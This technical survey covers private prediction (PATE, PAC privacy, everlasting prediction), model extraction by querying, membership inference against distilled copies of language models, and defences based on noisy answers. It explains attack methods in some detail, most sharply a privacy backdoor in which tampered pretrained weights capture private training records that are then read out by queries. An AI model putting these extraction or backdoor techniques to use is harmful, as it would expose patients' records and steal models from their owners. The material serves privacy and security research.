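*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) used less of the privacy budget through two changes. It replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, whose thinner tails overturn a clear vote less often, and it withheld an answer when too few teachers agreed. On MNIST, the top label needed about 200 of the 250 votes. Withholding an answer can also reveal something about the data, so the system adds noise to the vote count before comparing it with the threshold. Withholding answers on close votes saves much of the budget and loses little, because those labels are the most likely to be wrong.

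| Task | Version | Answers used | Total ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph (150 printed symbols) | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

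The last row required 5,000 teachers and 65 million training images, far more data than most owners have.

PATE also shows that answers noisy enough for DP can still transfer the function. An extraction attacker, like PATE's student, sends in unlabelled inputs, collects the answers and trains on them. Papernot, Song and colleagues liken the choice of queries for a student to model stealing. Each of the 100 MNIST answers protected the training images with an ε of 0.1, and the student trained with them was more accurate than the noisy vote it had learned from. An attacker with the same unlabelled images could have trained the same student without breaking the DP guarantee. These figures measure task accuracy on easy images, so they show that an attacker could get a useful model, but not how high its fidelity would be.

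Unlike private training, private prediction hinders an attacker by limiting the number of answers. A hospital with a budget of 246 answers would stop long before the 827 that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy linear models from their labels. But it would also stop answering its paying customers, and the MNIST student shows that a useful copy can require fewer answers than that.

### Private prediction or private training?

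For an owner who wants to keep answering queries, private training is usually better than adding noise to each answer. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compared the two in experiments, mostly at a total ε of 1. For linear classifiers on MNIST with δ = 0, voting among 256 models was the most accurate method until about 80 answers, when a private training method that adds noise to the training objective overtook it. With δ = 1/100,000, that method and DP-SGD were at least as good as voting, regardless of the number of answers. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, DP-SGD overtook voting after about five answers.

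The noise on each vote has to grow with the number of answers. Suppose the hospital wants a total ε of 1 under basic composition, and its classifiers split 200 to 50 on a query. For ten answers, each can have an ε of 0.1, so the noise scale is 20 and the majority label wins 99.9% of the time. For 80 answers, the scale is 160 and the majority wins 71% of the time. For 1,000 answers, the scale is 2,000, far more than the number of votes, and the majority wins 52% of the time. By contrast, a privately trained model's accuracy doesn't depend on how many queries it answers.

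van der Maaten and Hannun also tried adding noise directly to the scores of a linear model without splitting the data. This requires a limit on how far one record can move a score, which they could prove for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. The limit is 2K/(Nλ), where N is the number of records, λ is the strength of the penalty and K is √2 for the loss function they used. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, one record moves a score by at most 0.028. That sounds negligible, but to give 100 answers at a total ε of 1, the hospital would need noise with a scale of 2.8. A change of 2.8 in the log-odds turns a prediction of 50% into one of 94%. This method did poorly throughout the experiments, and its proof does not apply to neural networks.

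Voting still did better when training data were scarce, when customers needed only a few answers, or when ε was large. It also works with any kind of model, including decision trees, which DP-SGD can't train. The comparison was somewhat unfair to voting because it did not use PATE's accounting method that counts less privacy loss for one-sided votes, which the researchers suggest as an improvement. Neither approach did well on CIFAR-10. Without privacy, the network was 86.6% accurate, and even at ε = 5 the best private version was at least 30% worse.

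Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of training examples needed to answer many queries. According to earlier results summarised in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), answering m queries takes roughly VC·√m training examples, where VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. A linear classifier with 50 features has a VC dimension of 51. A hospital that wants to give 100 times as many answers therefore needs ten times as many patients. If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) replaces √m with a power of the logarithm of m, which grows far more slowly. However, the number of examples in its guarantee also grows with VC^3.5, which is about 950,000 for a VC dimension of 51, so the result would be of no use to a hospital with 10,000 patients. Other work allows unlimited queries by letting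 the hidden model change in response to the queries it receives.

### Many more answers under a different guarantee

DP's privacy accounting assumes the largest effect one record could have on a vote, even on queries where no record would make any difference. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) replaces DP with PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, under which the noise depends on how much the answers actually vary.

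To use this method, the hospital would draw up 128 lists of patients, with each patient on exactly 64 of them and about 5,000 names per list. It would train one model on each list, then choose one list at random and keep the choice secret. Only that list's model would supply answers. The hospital would use the other 127 models to measure how much an answer depends on which list was chosen.

If all 128 models give the same label for a query, that label contains no information about which list the hospital chose, so the hospital can return it without noise. If they disagree, the hospital adds Gaussian noise to the chosen model's answer before picking the label, in an amount based on their disagreement. An attacker who has seen earlier answers may consider some lists more likely than others, so after each answer the hospital works out what an ideal attacker would now believe and gives the more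 likely lists more weight when it sets the next noise level.

The method limits the mutual information between the secret list and all the answers together, a measure of how much the answers reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the list. If each answer may use b, then T answers use at most bT. Before seeing any answers, an attacker who guesses whether Anna is on the chosen list is right half the time. Afterwards, the probability s of a correct guess has to satisfy

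s·ln(2s) + (1 − s)·ln(2(1 − s)) ≤ bT

With b = 2^−32, a million answers use about 0.00023, which keeps s at or below 51.08%.

At this setting, the answers on CIFAR-10 were 87.8% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the same models without noise and 97.4% for a model trained on all the data. The method can give about 477 million answers before the limit on s reaches 73.1%, the limit DP sets at ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. Zhu and colleagues held a DP voting system to the same 73.1%, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing as the number of answers grew. They used a more exact form of composition than van der Maaten and Hannun and chose whichever number of groups worked best for the voting system, but they did not use PATE's accounting, which counts less privacy loss for one-sided votes.

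Accuracy hardly changed as b fell from 2^−16 to 2^−32, because a query needs no noise at any setting when all the models agree on it. Where the models disagree, a very small b makes the answer almost a random choice among the labels that at least one model predicted. The method therefore works best on tasks where models trained on different samples nearly always agree. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 77.8% without noise to 56.1%.

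### How PAC privacy differs from DP

Zhu and colleagues compare their results with DP by finding the ε that gives the same limit on membership inference. By this measure, a million answers correspond to an ε of about 0.04. But the two guarantees match only in that limit, and DP is stronger in several ways.

Apart from the allowance δ, DP's limit holds for every possible output. Mutual information is an average, so a limit on it can permit a rare but serious leak. For example, a system that publishes the entire secret list 2% of the time and otherwise publishes nothing has a mutual information of 0.02 × ln(128), or about 0.097. This fits within a total budget of 0.111, which corresponds to the 73.1% limit. DP with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 would forbid this system. Zhu and colleagues' method does not leak this way, but its guarantee alone does not rule out such a leak.

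The PAC guarantee also depends on the attacker knowing nothing else about which list was randomly chosen, whereas DP protects Anna even from someone who knows whether every other patient is in the data. If there are 128 lists and the attacker knows them all, finding out whether seven particular patients are on the chosen list usually narrows the possibilities to about two. The attacker may then know whether Anna is on it without sending any queries. Zhu and colleagues point out that a realistic attacker would not know the lists.

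Perhaps most important for the hospital, the guarantee covers which patients it selected from its pool of 10,000, not what the pool contains. If a system printed all 10,000 records for every query, the mutual information with the secret list would be zero, because the output would be the same whichever list the hospital had chosen. But an employer who wants to know if Anna has had cancer would learn it from her presence in the pool, whether or not she was selected. DP covers that case because it compares the hospital's data with and without her record.

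PAC privacy has an advantage over DP for groups. Guessing whether each of ten patients is on the list is harder than guessing about one, so for the same amount of mutual information, the attacker's maximum success rate is lower. DP's guarantee is weaker for groups, because the ε for ten patients is ten times the ε for one.

Zhu and colleagues also apply their limit to model extraction, and calculate that an attacker's chance of success after a million answers is below 1%. But they count an attempt as successful only if the copy exactly matches the model trained on the secret list. An attacker who knew all 128 models and guessed at random would succeed 0.78% of the time, and the answers improve on that only slightly. The 128 models are similar, so an attacker who wants a good classifier doesn't need to know which one was trained on the secret list.

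Their own experiment shows how much of a model's function a student can learn from its private answers. They collected private labels for 210,000 public images, discarded those where the noise might have changed the label, and trained a student on the remaining 84,000 or so. The student was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the private answers themselves. Membership inference could succeed at most 50.49% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. As with PATE, answers that revealed almost nothing about who was in the training data were enough to train a useful model.

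### When every word is an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate answer, so a single reply can use hundreds. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes two earlier systems, SubMix and PMixED, that applied private prediction to text generation. Both train several models on separate parts of the private text and combine their predictions with those of a public model, which wasn't trained on that text and so can't reveal anything about it.

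SubMix mixes the private models' probabilities for the next token with the public model's. It gives the private models more weight when they agree, much as PATE counts less privacy loss for a one-sided vote. SubMix guarantees a relaxed form of DP, whereas PMixED guarantees standard DP. PMixED moves each private model's probabilities towards the public model's until the difference is below a set limit, then averages them. It also uses only a random sample of the private models for each token, which makes any one record less likely to affect the output. The total privacy budget has to cover all the tokens, so the more text PMixED generates, the closer it must stay to the public model. A later version, AdaPMixED, reduces the privacy loss on suitable queries, but its total privacy loss then depends on which queries users send.

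Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani adapted PAC privacy to text. They made 128 private versions of GPT-2-small, a public language model with 124 million parameters, by training separate sets of additional weights on overlapping halves of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, the public model supplies its 200 most likely candidates, and each private version votes for one. When each version voted for its most likely candidate, all 128 agreed on 83% of tokens, so these needed no noise.

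The researchers then compared their method with their own implementation of PMixED, holding both to the 73.1% limit on membership inference. The public model predicted the next token correctly 24.4% of the time. The PAC method reached 30.9% whether the budget had to cover 100 tokens or a million. PMixED reached 26.4% for 100 tokens and 24.5% for a million, where the public model alone supplied 85% of the tokens. These PMixED results use the more generous of two ways of calculating its budget. However, the small set of articles limited PMixED to 32 private models, while its developers had used 80, and it provided a stronger guarantee than the PAC method.

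The researchers saw what that difference can mean in practice when they planted artificial strings in the training text to test whether the models would memorise them. Ordinary training never made a string the models' first choice, so they forced the 64 versions whose training data included a particular string to vote for it. Without noise, the output showed almost perfectly whether the secret version was one of those 64. With b = 2^−16, the output no longer revealed this, but the string still appeared about half the time, whether or not the secret version had memorised it.

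If the string were a sentence from Anna's medical notes, the PAC guarantee would hide whether the chosen list included her, but users could still read the sentence. A model that had never seen Anna's notes would almost never produce the sentence, so a system that satisfies DP with a small ε and δ would almost never produce it either.

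## When does copying a model expose its training data?

Private prediction relies on keeping the model hidden, but a fixed model can't stay hidden if it answers unlimited queries. Suppose the hospital's model uses a single test result with 1,000 possible values. An attacker who asks about each value once has a complete table of the model's answers, which is a copy with perfect fidelity. Naor, Nissim, Stemmer and Yan point out in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that hiding such a model gains nothing over releasing it. If the 1,000 answers together satisfy DP, so does the table, and the hospital could publish it with the same privacy guarantee.

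With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^15 possible patients, too many for anyone to ask about. A DP guarantee for an unlimited stream of queries must still hold against an attacker who asks about every one. The hospital therefore needs at least as many training records as it would need to publish a model privately, so private prediction loses the advantage of needing fewer records.

### Why changing the model is not enough

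Replacing the hospital's hidden model from time to time doesn't prevent this if the replacements depend only on the original training set, as Naor and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 shows. Suppose a predictor starts with n records, answers queries indefinitely using only those records, and keeps its error rate below α except with a small probability β. The theorem turns this predictor into a private learner, a procedure that publishes a classifier under DP, with the same ε and δ. The learner's error rate is at most a constant times α, and it needs on the order of n·log(1/β) records.

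In the proof, an algorithm copies the predictor by sending it |X|·ln|X|·ln(1/β) random queries, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For 1,000 possible inputs and β = 5%, that is about 20,700 queries, enough that every input almost certainly comes up at least once. For each input, the algorithm picks one of the recorded answers at random and enters it in a table.

The attacker queries the values in random order because the predictor may change between queries. If the order were fixed, the predictor could be wrong about only one value at a time and still answer every query incorrectly, by moving its error to each value just as the attacker asked about it. A predictor whose changes don't depend on the queries can't do this when the order is random, so the table's expected error rate is at most α, and the chance that it reaches 8α is at most one in eight.

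To make failure less likely, the proof repeats the process with 104·ln(1/β) separate groups of n records and combines the resulting tables by a vote on each input. The final table has an error rate of at most 24α with probability at least 1 − β. Each record belongs to only one group, so the privacy losses don't accumulate, and building the final table is post-processing of DP answers. At β = 5% the proof needs about 310 groups, which is a lot of extra data, but the number of groups doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

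Learning a threshold function, such as the hospital's rule that patients above a cutoff will return, takes more data with privacy. Without privacy, the number of patients needed doesn't depend on |X|. For a private learner with δ = 0, it grows with the logarithm of |X|, so going from 1,000 possible values to a million doubles it. With a positive δ, it grows with the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. In base 2, the iterated logarithm is 5 for both a million values and 2^65,536 values.

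That growth is too slow to matter for a real hospital, but it never stops. If the test result can be any real number, no finite set of records is enough to learn the cutoff privately. By Theorem 3.3, no finite set is enough either for a predictor that answers indefinitely using only its training records.

### Learning from the queries

Naor and colleagues avoid these limits by using the queries as new training data. In each round, their predictor answers queries by a noisy vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of its training set. The queries from that round then become the training set for the next one.

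The noisy answers contain mistakes, so the predictor can't reuse them as labels. Instead, it privately selects one rule that fits a sample of the old training data well and relabels the queries with that rule. It also halves the allowed error in each round, so the total error added by relabelling never exceeds a fixed limit.

For this to continue indefinitely, each round has to produce more examples than it used. With T classifiers voting, the privacy budget covers roughly T² answers. If the class of rules has VC dimension d, each classifier needs about d examples. A training set of size n therefore supports about n/d classifiers and (n/d)² answers, which exceeds n once n is larger than d². So the initial training set has to grow with the square of the VC dimension, but not with the number of queries or possible inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. For threshold functions, a constant number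 of records is enough even when the test result can be any real number.

The method shows what is possible, but the hospital could not install it. The formula for the initial training set contains a constant above ten billion, and the relabelling step requires too much computation to be practical for many classes of rules.

It also doesn't prevent copying. As with PATE, someone can train a useful classifier on the answers without weakening the protection of the training records.

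Using queries as training data creates a new privacy problem, however. If a clinic asks about a patient called Ben, his details may influence the answers that other clinics receive later. The definition of private everlasting prediction therefore protects each query as well as each training record. It assumes an attacker who chooses every other input and sees every answer except the one about Ben, which goes to his own clinic. Replacing Ben's query with another may change the probability of anything this attacker sees by at most the usual factor e^ε, plus δ.

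This privacy guarantee holds whatever queries an attacker sends, but the accuracy guarantee holds only if the queries come from the same population as the training data. A competitor could send unusual queries to spoil the next round's training set. Stemmer's follow-up paper, *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, requires the predictor to stay accurate for genuine patients when only a fraction γ of the queries are genuine. Adapting the original method this way multiplies the size of the initial training set by about 1/(αγ), where α is the permitted error. If α is 5% and half the queries are genuine, the set must be about 40 times as large. Part of the increase is needed because an attacker's queries can all produce close votes, which use up the privacy budget.

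Stemmer also removes a hidden limit on the number of queries. Because δ has to be much smaller than one over the number of queries, and a smaller δ requires more training records, a fixed training set could support only a limited number of queries. Stemmer reduces δ over time so that its sum over all queries stays small. The required size of the training set then depends on that sum instead of on the number of queries. The new privacy definition is somewhat weaker than the standard one, but it still rules out a system that eventually reveals someone's data.

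The follow-up also gives an efficient method for rules that check whether each feature lies within a certain range. The training set it needs grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than the square of that number. The method keeps a small set of examples near each end of each range. A query that falls among those examples uses some of the privacy budget, but it can also replace one of them.

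### Attacking the records through a copy

Copying an ordinary model can be the first step of an attack on its training records. The clearest case is kernel logistic regression, which stores some of its training examples as parameters. Shokri and colleagues note that extracting such a model reveals those examples. If the hospital used one, anyone who extracted it would also get some of the patients' records.

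Most models don't store records so openly, but an attacker can still run membership inference on a copy. This has practical advantages over attacking the original, because the attacker can query the copy without limit, inspect its parameters, and avoid sending Anna's details to the hospital.

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, measured how much a distilled student model reveals about which examples were in its teacher's training data. They trained teachers on private data, and students on the teachers' probabilities for separate examples. The datasets included images, text, shopping records and hospital discharge records. They adapted the LiRA membership attack to train many shadow teachers and distill a student from each. The attacker has to know which examples the student was trained on, and someone who has just copied a model does, because those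 examples are their own queries.

Membership inference became less accurate on average after distillation, but many records gained almost no protection. For the least protected 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the images, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. Records that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

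The students were not trained on these records, so the information must have reached them through the teacher's answers about other examples. One of the private images was a red parrot labelled "bird". Using the teacher's answers about ten other images, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds, but the others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. Similarly, a patient with a rare combination of test results could affect the hospital's predictions for other patients who share only some of them.

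Training a student only post-processes its teacher's answers, so the student can't contain more information about the private records than those answers do. Yet Jagielski and colleagues found that their attack worked better on the students than on the answers. They suggest that training a student fills in the gaps between the answers, which makes the information easier to find. An attacker may therefore benefit from building a copy even after collecting all the answers.

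More faithful copies should reveal more about the training data. *Marich* (2023) is a copying attack that selects its queries from public data. Membership inference usually gave results closer to those for the original model when run on Marich's copies than on copies made with other ways of choosing queries.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) tests a more extreme case, in which the teacher had memorised its training data without learning any general rule. In one experiment, a small transformer memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic, and students then trained on its probabilities for some of them. With enough sums, the students got all the remaining ones right, although they had never seen them. They still did badly on sums that the teacher hadn't trained on, so they had acquired what it memorised by closely copying its function, without working out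 the arithmetic.

This depended on how much information each answer carried. When the researchers sharpened the probabilities until they were almost plain labels, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher. Returning only "yes" or "no" may therefore protect the hospital's records from this kind of transfer, besides making the model harder to copy.

### How much do copies of language models retain?

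Experiments on language models suggest different levels of risk depending on what they measure. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 instruction-response pairs, then distilled them with six methods, using a separate set of 5,500. They report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for students ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the method, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the best attack on each teacher.

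These averages overstate the leak for an attacker who needs to be sure about one person. When the attacks wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, they correctly identified on average only about 1.6% of members from the GPT-2 students and 1.8% from the OPT students. Students trained directly on text their teacher had generated were among the most exposed by this measure. That is a concern for copying because text is often all an outsider can get.

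*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks were about equally accurate overall against teacher and student models. The attacks correctly identified more training-set members in students, but also mistook more non-members for members, so the higher detection rate doesn't mean that students contain more information than their teachers.

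Copies seem much less likely to repeat training text word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages and distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size trained on the same passages without distillation had memorised 0.17%.

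Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student reproduced 18. A student trained on the teacher's generated text, instead of its probabilities, reproduced 50 passages of this kind.

These figures probably overstate what an outsider's copy would repeat, because the first student trained directly on the private passages and the second trained on continuations of their opening words. An attacker without the passages would have to find other prompts that led the teacher to reproduce them. However, a model can reveal that a record was in its training data without being able to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues found that the two risks often affected different tasks. Membership was easiest to infer for creative writing, while classification and questions about a supplied text produced the most memorisation.

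Stronger attacks can also find leaks that earlier tests missed. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher corrects the student's probabilities token by token. The teacher's input includes a confidential reference answer, but the student's contains only the question. To test whether a record was used, the attack has the student generate new text and looks for tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without that record. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the attack reached an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student.

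This attacker needs a lot of information, including the full record, the teacher and the training details. But for one of the mathematics students, a standard test based on how well the model predicted the reference answer gave an AUC of only 0.516, barely better than guessing. An owner who relied on that test would have concluded that the student was safe.

The training data may also be worth stealing for its own sake. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a model can reproduce proprietary examples its developer paid for, a competitor who trains on its outputs may obtain some of them. Such a leak harms the developer even if the examples contain no information about real people.

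### Reading a record out of the weights

An attacker who can prepare the model in advance may need to copy only a small part of it. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes a pretrained model with altered weights. The victim downloads it and continues training it on private data.

The attacker sets up some of the model's units to capture private records. Each unit computes w·x + b and passes on the result only if it is positive, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is an adjustable constant. The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs activate the unit. When a private record does, the gradient for w is a multiple of x, so the training step adds a scaled copy of the record to the weights. The attacker has also connected the unit to the output through a very large weight. This usually makes the step so big that the unit never activates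 again, so later records can't overwrite the captured one.

An attacker who can see the weights can read the record from them, but one who can only send queries must first extract the weights of the unit that stores it. The attacker sets every input value except one to zero, then varies that one to find the level c at which the unit switches on and the output starts to change. At that point c = −b/w₁, where b is the unit's bias and w₁ is the weight on the chosen value. Since b is the same for every input value, c reveals each weight up to a common factor, and repeating this for each input value recovers the whole record. Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, with fewer than 10,000 queries.

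This query-only reconstruction was demonstrated on a small network that accepted arbitrary numbers as input. The attack also depends on the tampered weights, so copying part of an ordinary model would not normally reveal a complete record. The hospital would be at risk if it had started from an untrusted pretrained model.

DP-SGD still limits the leak in that situation, because it clips each gradient and adds noise whatever the starting weights are. But Feng and Tramèr used a similar trap for membership inference and came close to the maximum leak that the DP guarantee allows, using only the finished model's answers. When an attacker may have supplied the starting model, it is therefore unsafe to accept an ε above 8 on the grounds that known attacks on ordinary models fall far short of the limit, as developers sometimes do.

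### What a copy inherits

If the hospital trains its model with DP, the guarantee also covers every copy, because copying is post-processing of the model's answers. The same limit on membership inference therefore applies whether an attacker studies a perfect copy, a copy of a copy, or a hundred copies together. The guarantee does not cover other data the attacker adds, such as the records of another clinic's patients.

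A copy trained on the answers from private prediction inherits the answers' privacy guarantee, as PATE's student does. The hidden classifiers don't have that guarantee, because the hospital trained them without noise. If someone breaks into the hospital's computers and takes the classifier files, the noise on the answers doesn't protect the patients' data.

A copy of an unprotected model can't reveal more about the training records than the answers used to make it, and that is the only general limit. A poor copy may reveal very little, but the hospital couldn't guarantee its patients an upper limit on what a copy would reveal. A perfect copy of a kernel logistic regression model would contain some of their records in full.

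## How many more queries does random noise force on an extraction attacker?

The hospital can make its model harder to copy by returning some wrong answers. Suppose it flips each "yes" or "no" with probability ρ. An attacker then has to learn from noisy labels, a problem researchers have long studied. If ρ is below one half, the attacker can still copy the model by sending more queries, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

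*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treats the attacker as an active learner, an algorithm that chooses its own questions. Suppose the hospital predicts that patients will return if one test result, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, is above a cutoff. An attacker who asks about 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range finds the cutoff to the nearest whole number in ten queries. An attacker who asked about random results would need about a thousand. But halving the range works only if every answer is right, and with ρ at 10%, all ten are right only 35% of the time.

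### Outvoting the noise

The simplest remedy is to ask each question r times and take the majority answer. On average, r(1 − ρ) of the answers are right, so the majority can be wrong only if the number of right answers falls at least r(½ − ρ) short of that average. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of such a shortfall to

e^(−r(1 − 2ρ)²/8)

If copying the model without noise takes q different queries, the chance that any of the q majorities is wrong is at most q times this. Setting that product equal to a small failure probability β and solving for r gives

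r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/β)

Proposition 1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues shows that an attack that needs q queries without noise needs at most r·q with it, and that its chance of failure rises from β to at most 2β. The result holds for any binary classifier, as long as the chance of a wrong answer stays below one half on every input. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, would reduce the 8 to a 2.

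Flipping labels with probability ρ is randomised response, with ε = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) for each answer. A smaller ε means that one answer reveals less about the model's true label.

| Flip probability ρ | ε of one answer | Repeats for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 5 |
| 27% | 1.0 | 23 |
| 40% | 0.41 | about 130 |
| 45% | 0.20 | about 540 |
| 49% | 0.04 | about 13,500 |

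For small ε, 1 − 2ρ is close to ε/2, so halving ε forces the attacker to send four times as many queries. But honest customers receive the same noisy answers. At ρ = 40%, a clinic that asks once about each patient gets the opposite of the model's prediction for 40% of them. The clinic could also repeat each query 130 times, but it would have to pay for those repeats with every new patient, whereas an attacker stops paying once the copy is finished.

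### The price of copying a noisy linear model

Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted the queries needed to copy linear classifiers that return only labels. The largest classifier had 64 features and was trained on handwritten digits. Without noise, copying it took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. With 40% of the labels flipped, it took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. In both cases, the copy's weights were within 0.0001 of the original's after both sets were scaled to length one. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, such a copy would disagree with the original on about one input in 30,000.

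Proposition 1 allows far more queries than that. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and β = 5%, it gives 1,960 repeats of each query, or about 1.8 million queries costing $176. The measured cost was much lower because the researchers didn't use majority voting.

They also used a different algorithm for each figure, so the forty-fold increase is not purely due to noise. The 900 queries come from version space approximation, which keeps track of the weights that fit all the answers so far and picks the next query to rule out as many as possible. A single flipped label could make it rule out the correct weights. The 36,546 queries come from dimension coupling, which splits the problem into many lower-dimensional ones and tolerates flipped labels. Dimension coupling requires the value of ρ in advance, although an attacker could estimate it by repeating a few queries.

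A fairer comparison is with dimension coupling without noise, which took about 720 queries to get within 0.01 of the original weights. Its query count grows with the logarithm of the precision, so getting within 0.0001 should take at most twice as many. By that estimate, the noise multiplied the number of queries by between 25 and 50.

A rough information count suggests that attackers can't do much better. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and identifying a linear model with 64 features this precisely takes about 840 bits, so 900 queries is close to the minimum. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits, which raises the minimum to about 29,000 queries, not far below the 36,546 measured. Those 29,000 queries would cost $2.90 at Amazon's price, and an attacker who accepted a less precise copy would need fewer.

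Proposition 1 doesn't apply if some answers are close to coin tosses, as they are when a provider concentrates the noise near the decision boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a related defence, which draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. Both of their algorithms failed against it because they send most of their queries close to the boundary, where the classifiers disagree. A cruder attack succeeded by sending random inputs from all directions, adding up those labelled "yes" and subtracting those labelled "no". The errors cancel, so the total points in the direction of the original weights. Getting within 0.1 of the weights took at most about 10,000 queries, but getting within 0.001 took about ten million, or $1,000 worth.

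### Which functions can noisy answers hide?

Linear classifiers are easy to learn from noisy answers, but some functions are not. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) worked out which functions can be learned under local privacy, where each person randomises their own record before anyone else sees it. They call a procedure an ε-local randomiser if it satisfies ε-DP on a dataset of one record.

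In extraction, the label for each query takes the place of a person's record. The provider randomises only the label, and the attacker already knows the input, so the attacker has an easier task than a learner under local privacy.

The answer depends on statistical queries. A statistical-query learner uses population averages rather than individual examples. For each function it submits, it receives a value within a tolerance τ of that function's true average over the population. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that a class of functions is learnable from locally private answers if and only if it is learnable from statistical queries, with at most a polynomial difference in the resources required.

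One half of the proof replaces each statistical query with private answers. Each person computes the query's function on their own record and adds Laplace noise, and the learner averages the results. If the function's values lie between −1 and 1, a learner that makes t statistical queries needs about t·log(t/β)/(ε²τ²) people, up to a constant factor. The other half shows that a statistical-query learner can imitate any local randomiser. Because changing the record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, the learner can generate an output from an arbitrary record, then accept or reject it with a probability estimated from a statistical query.

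Suppose an attacker wants to know how the hospital model's answers relate to one yes-or-no feature. The attacker codes the answer and the feature each as +1 or −1 and averages their product over many patients. If the true average is 0.10, randomly flipping 40% of the answers shrinks it to 0.02, because each flip reverses the sign of a product. The attacker can divide by 0.2 to recover 0.10, but needs 25 times as many queries for the same precision. Most known methods of learning from noisy data use averages like this one, so flipping answers slows them down but doesn't stop them.

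The main exception is parity. Suppose the hospital's model used a secret subset of its 50 yes-or-no features, and answered "yes" when a patient had an odd number of them. Without noise, this would be easy to learn, because each answer gives a linear equation modulo 2, and 50 independent equations determine the subset. But averages don't help. On random patients, a guess that is wrong about a single feature agrees with the model half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about all of them, so a learner can't tell when it is getting closer. The number of statistical queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

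Solving the equations also fails if some answers are wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, a set of 50 answers is entirely correct about once in 200 tries, and with 40% flipped, about once in 120 billion. Cryptographers have based several schemes on the assumption that nobody can efficiently learn parity functions from random noisy examples. This difficulty comes from the noise on each answer, not from privacy in general. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues give an efficient DP algorithm that learns parity functions when a trusted party holds all the records.

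An extraction attacker, however, can choose its queries instead of relying on random examples. If the attacker asks about a patient with only one of the 50 features, the true answer is "yes" exactly when that feature is in the secret set. The attacker can recover the whole set by repeating each of these 50 queries and taking the majority answer. By Proposition 1, about 85,000 queries are enough at ρ = 40% for a 99% chance of success. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns a broader class, decision trees that test a parity at each branch, from a polynomial number of chosen queries. Parity therefore offers little protection to a provider that answers questions about any input. A useful medical model is also unlikely to resemble a parity function, since individual test results usually correlate with the outcome.

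### Adding noise to scores

Many providers return numerical scores instead of labels. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a model's logits (its raw scores for each class), but only for accounts that a detector has flagged as possible attackers.

The same noise can be harmless to one model and ruin another, because some models have much larger logits. Caliber therefore measures the noise against the model's margin, the gap between its two highest logits. If S is the median margin on a set of test examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, the noise intensity is

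v = σ²/S²

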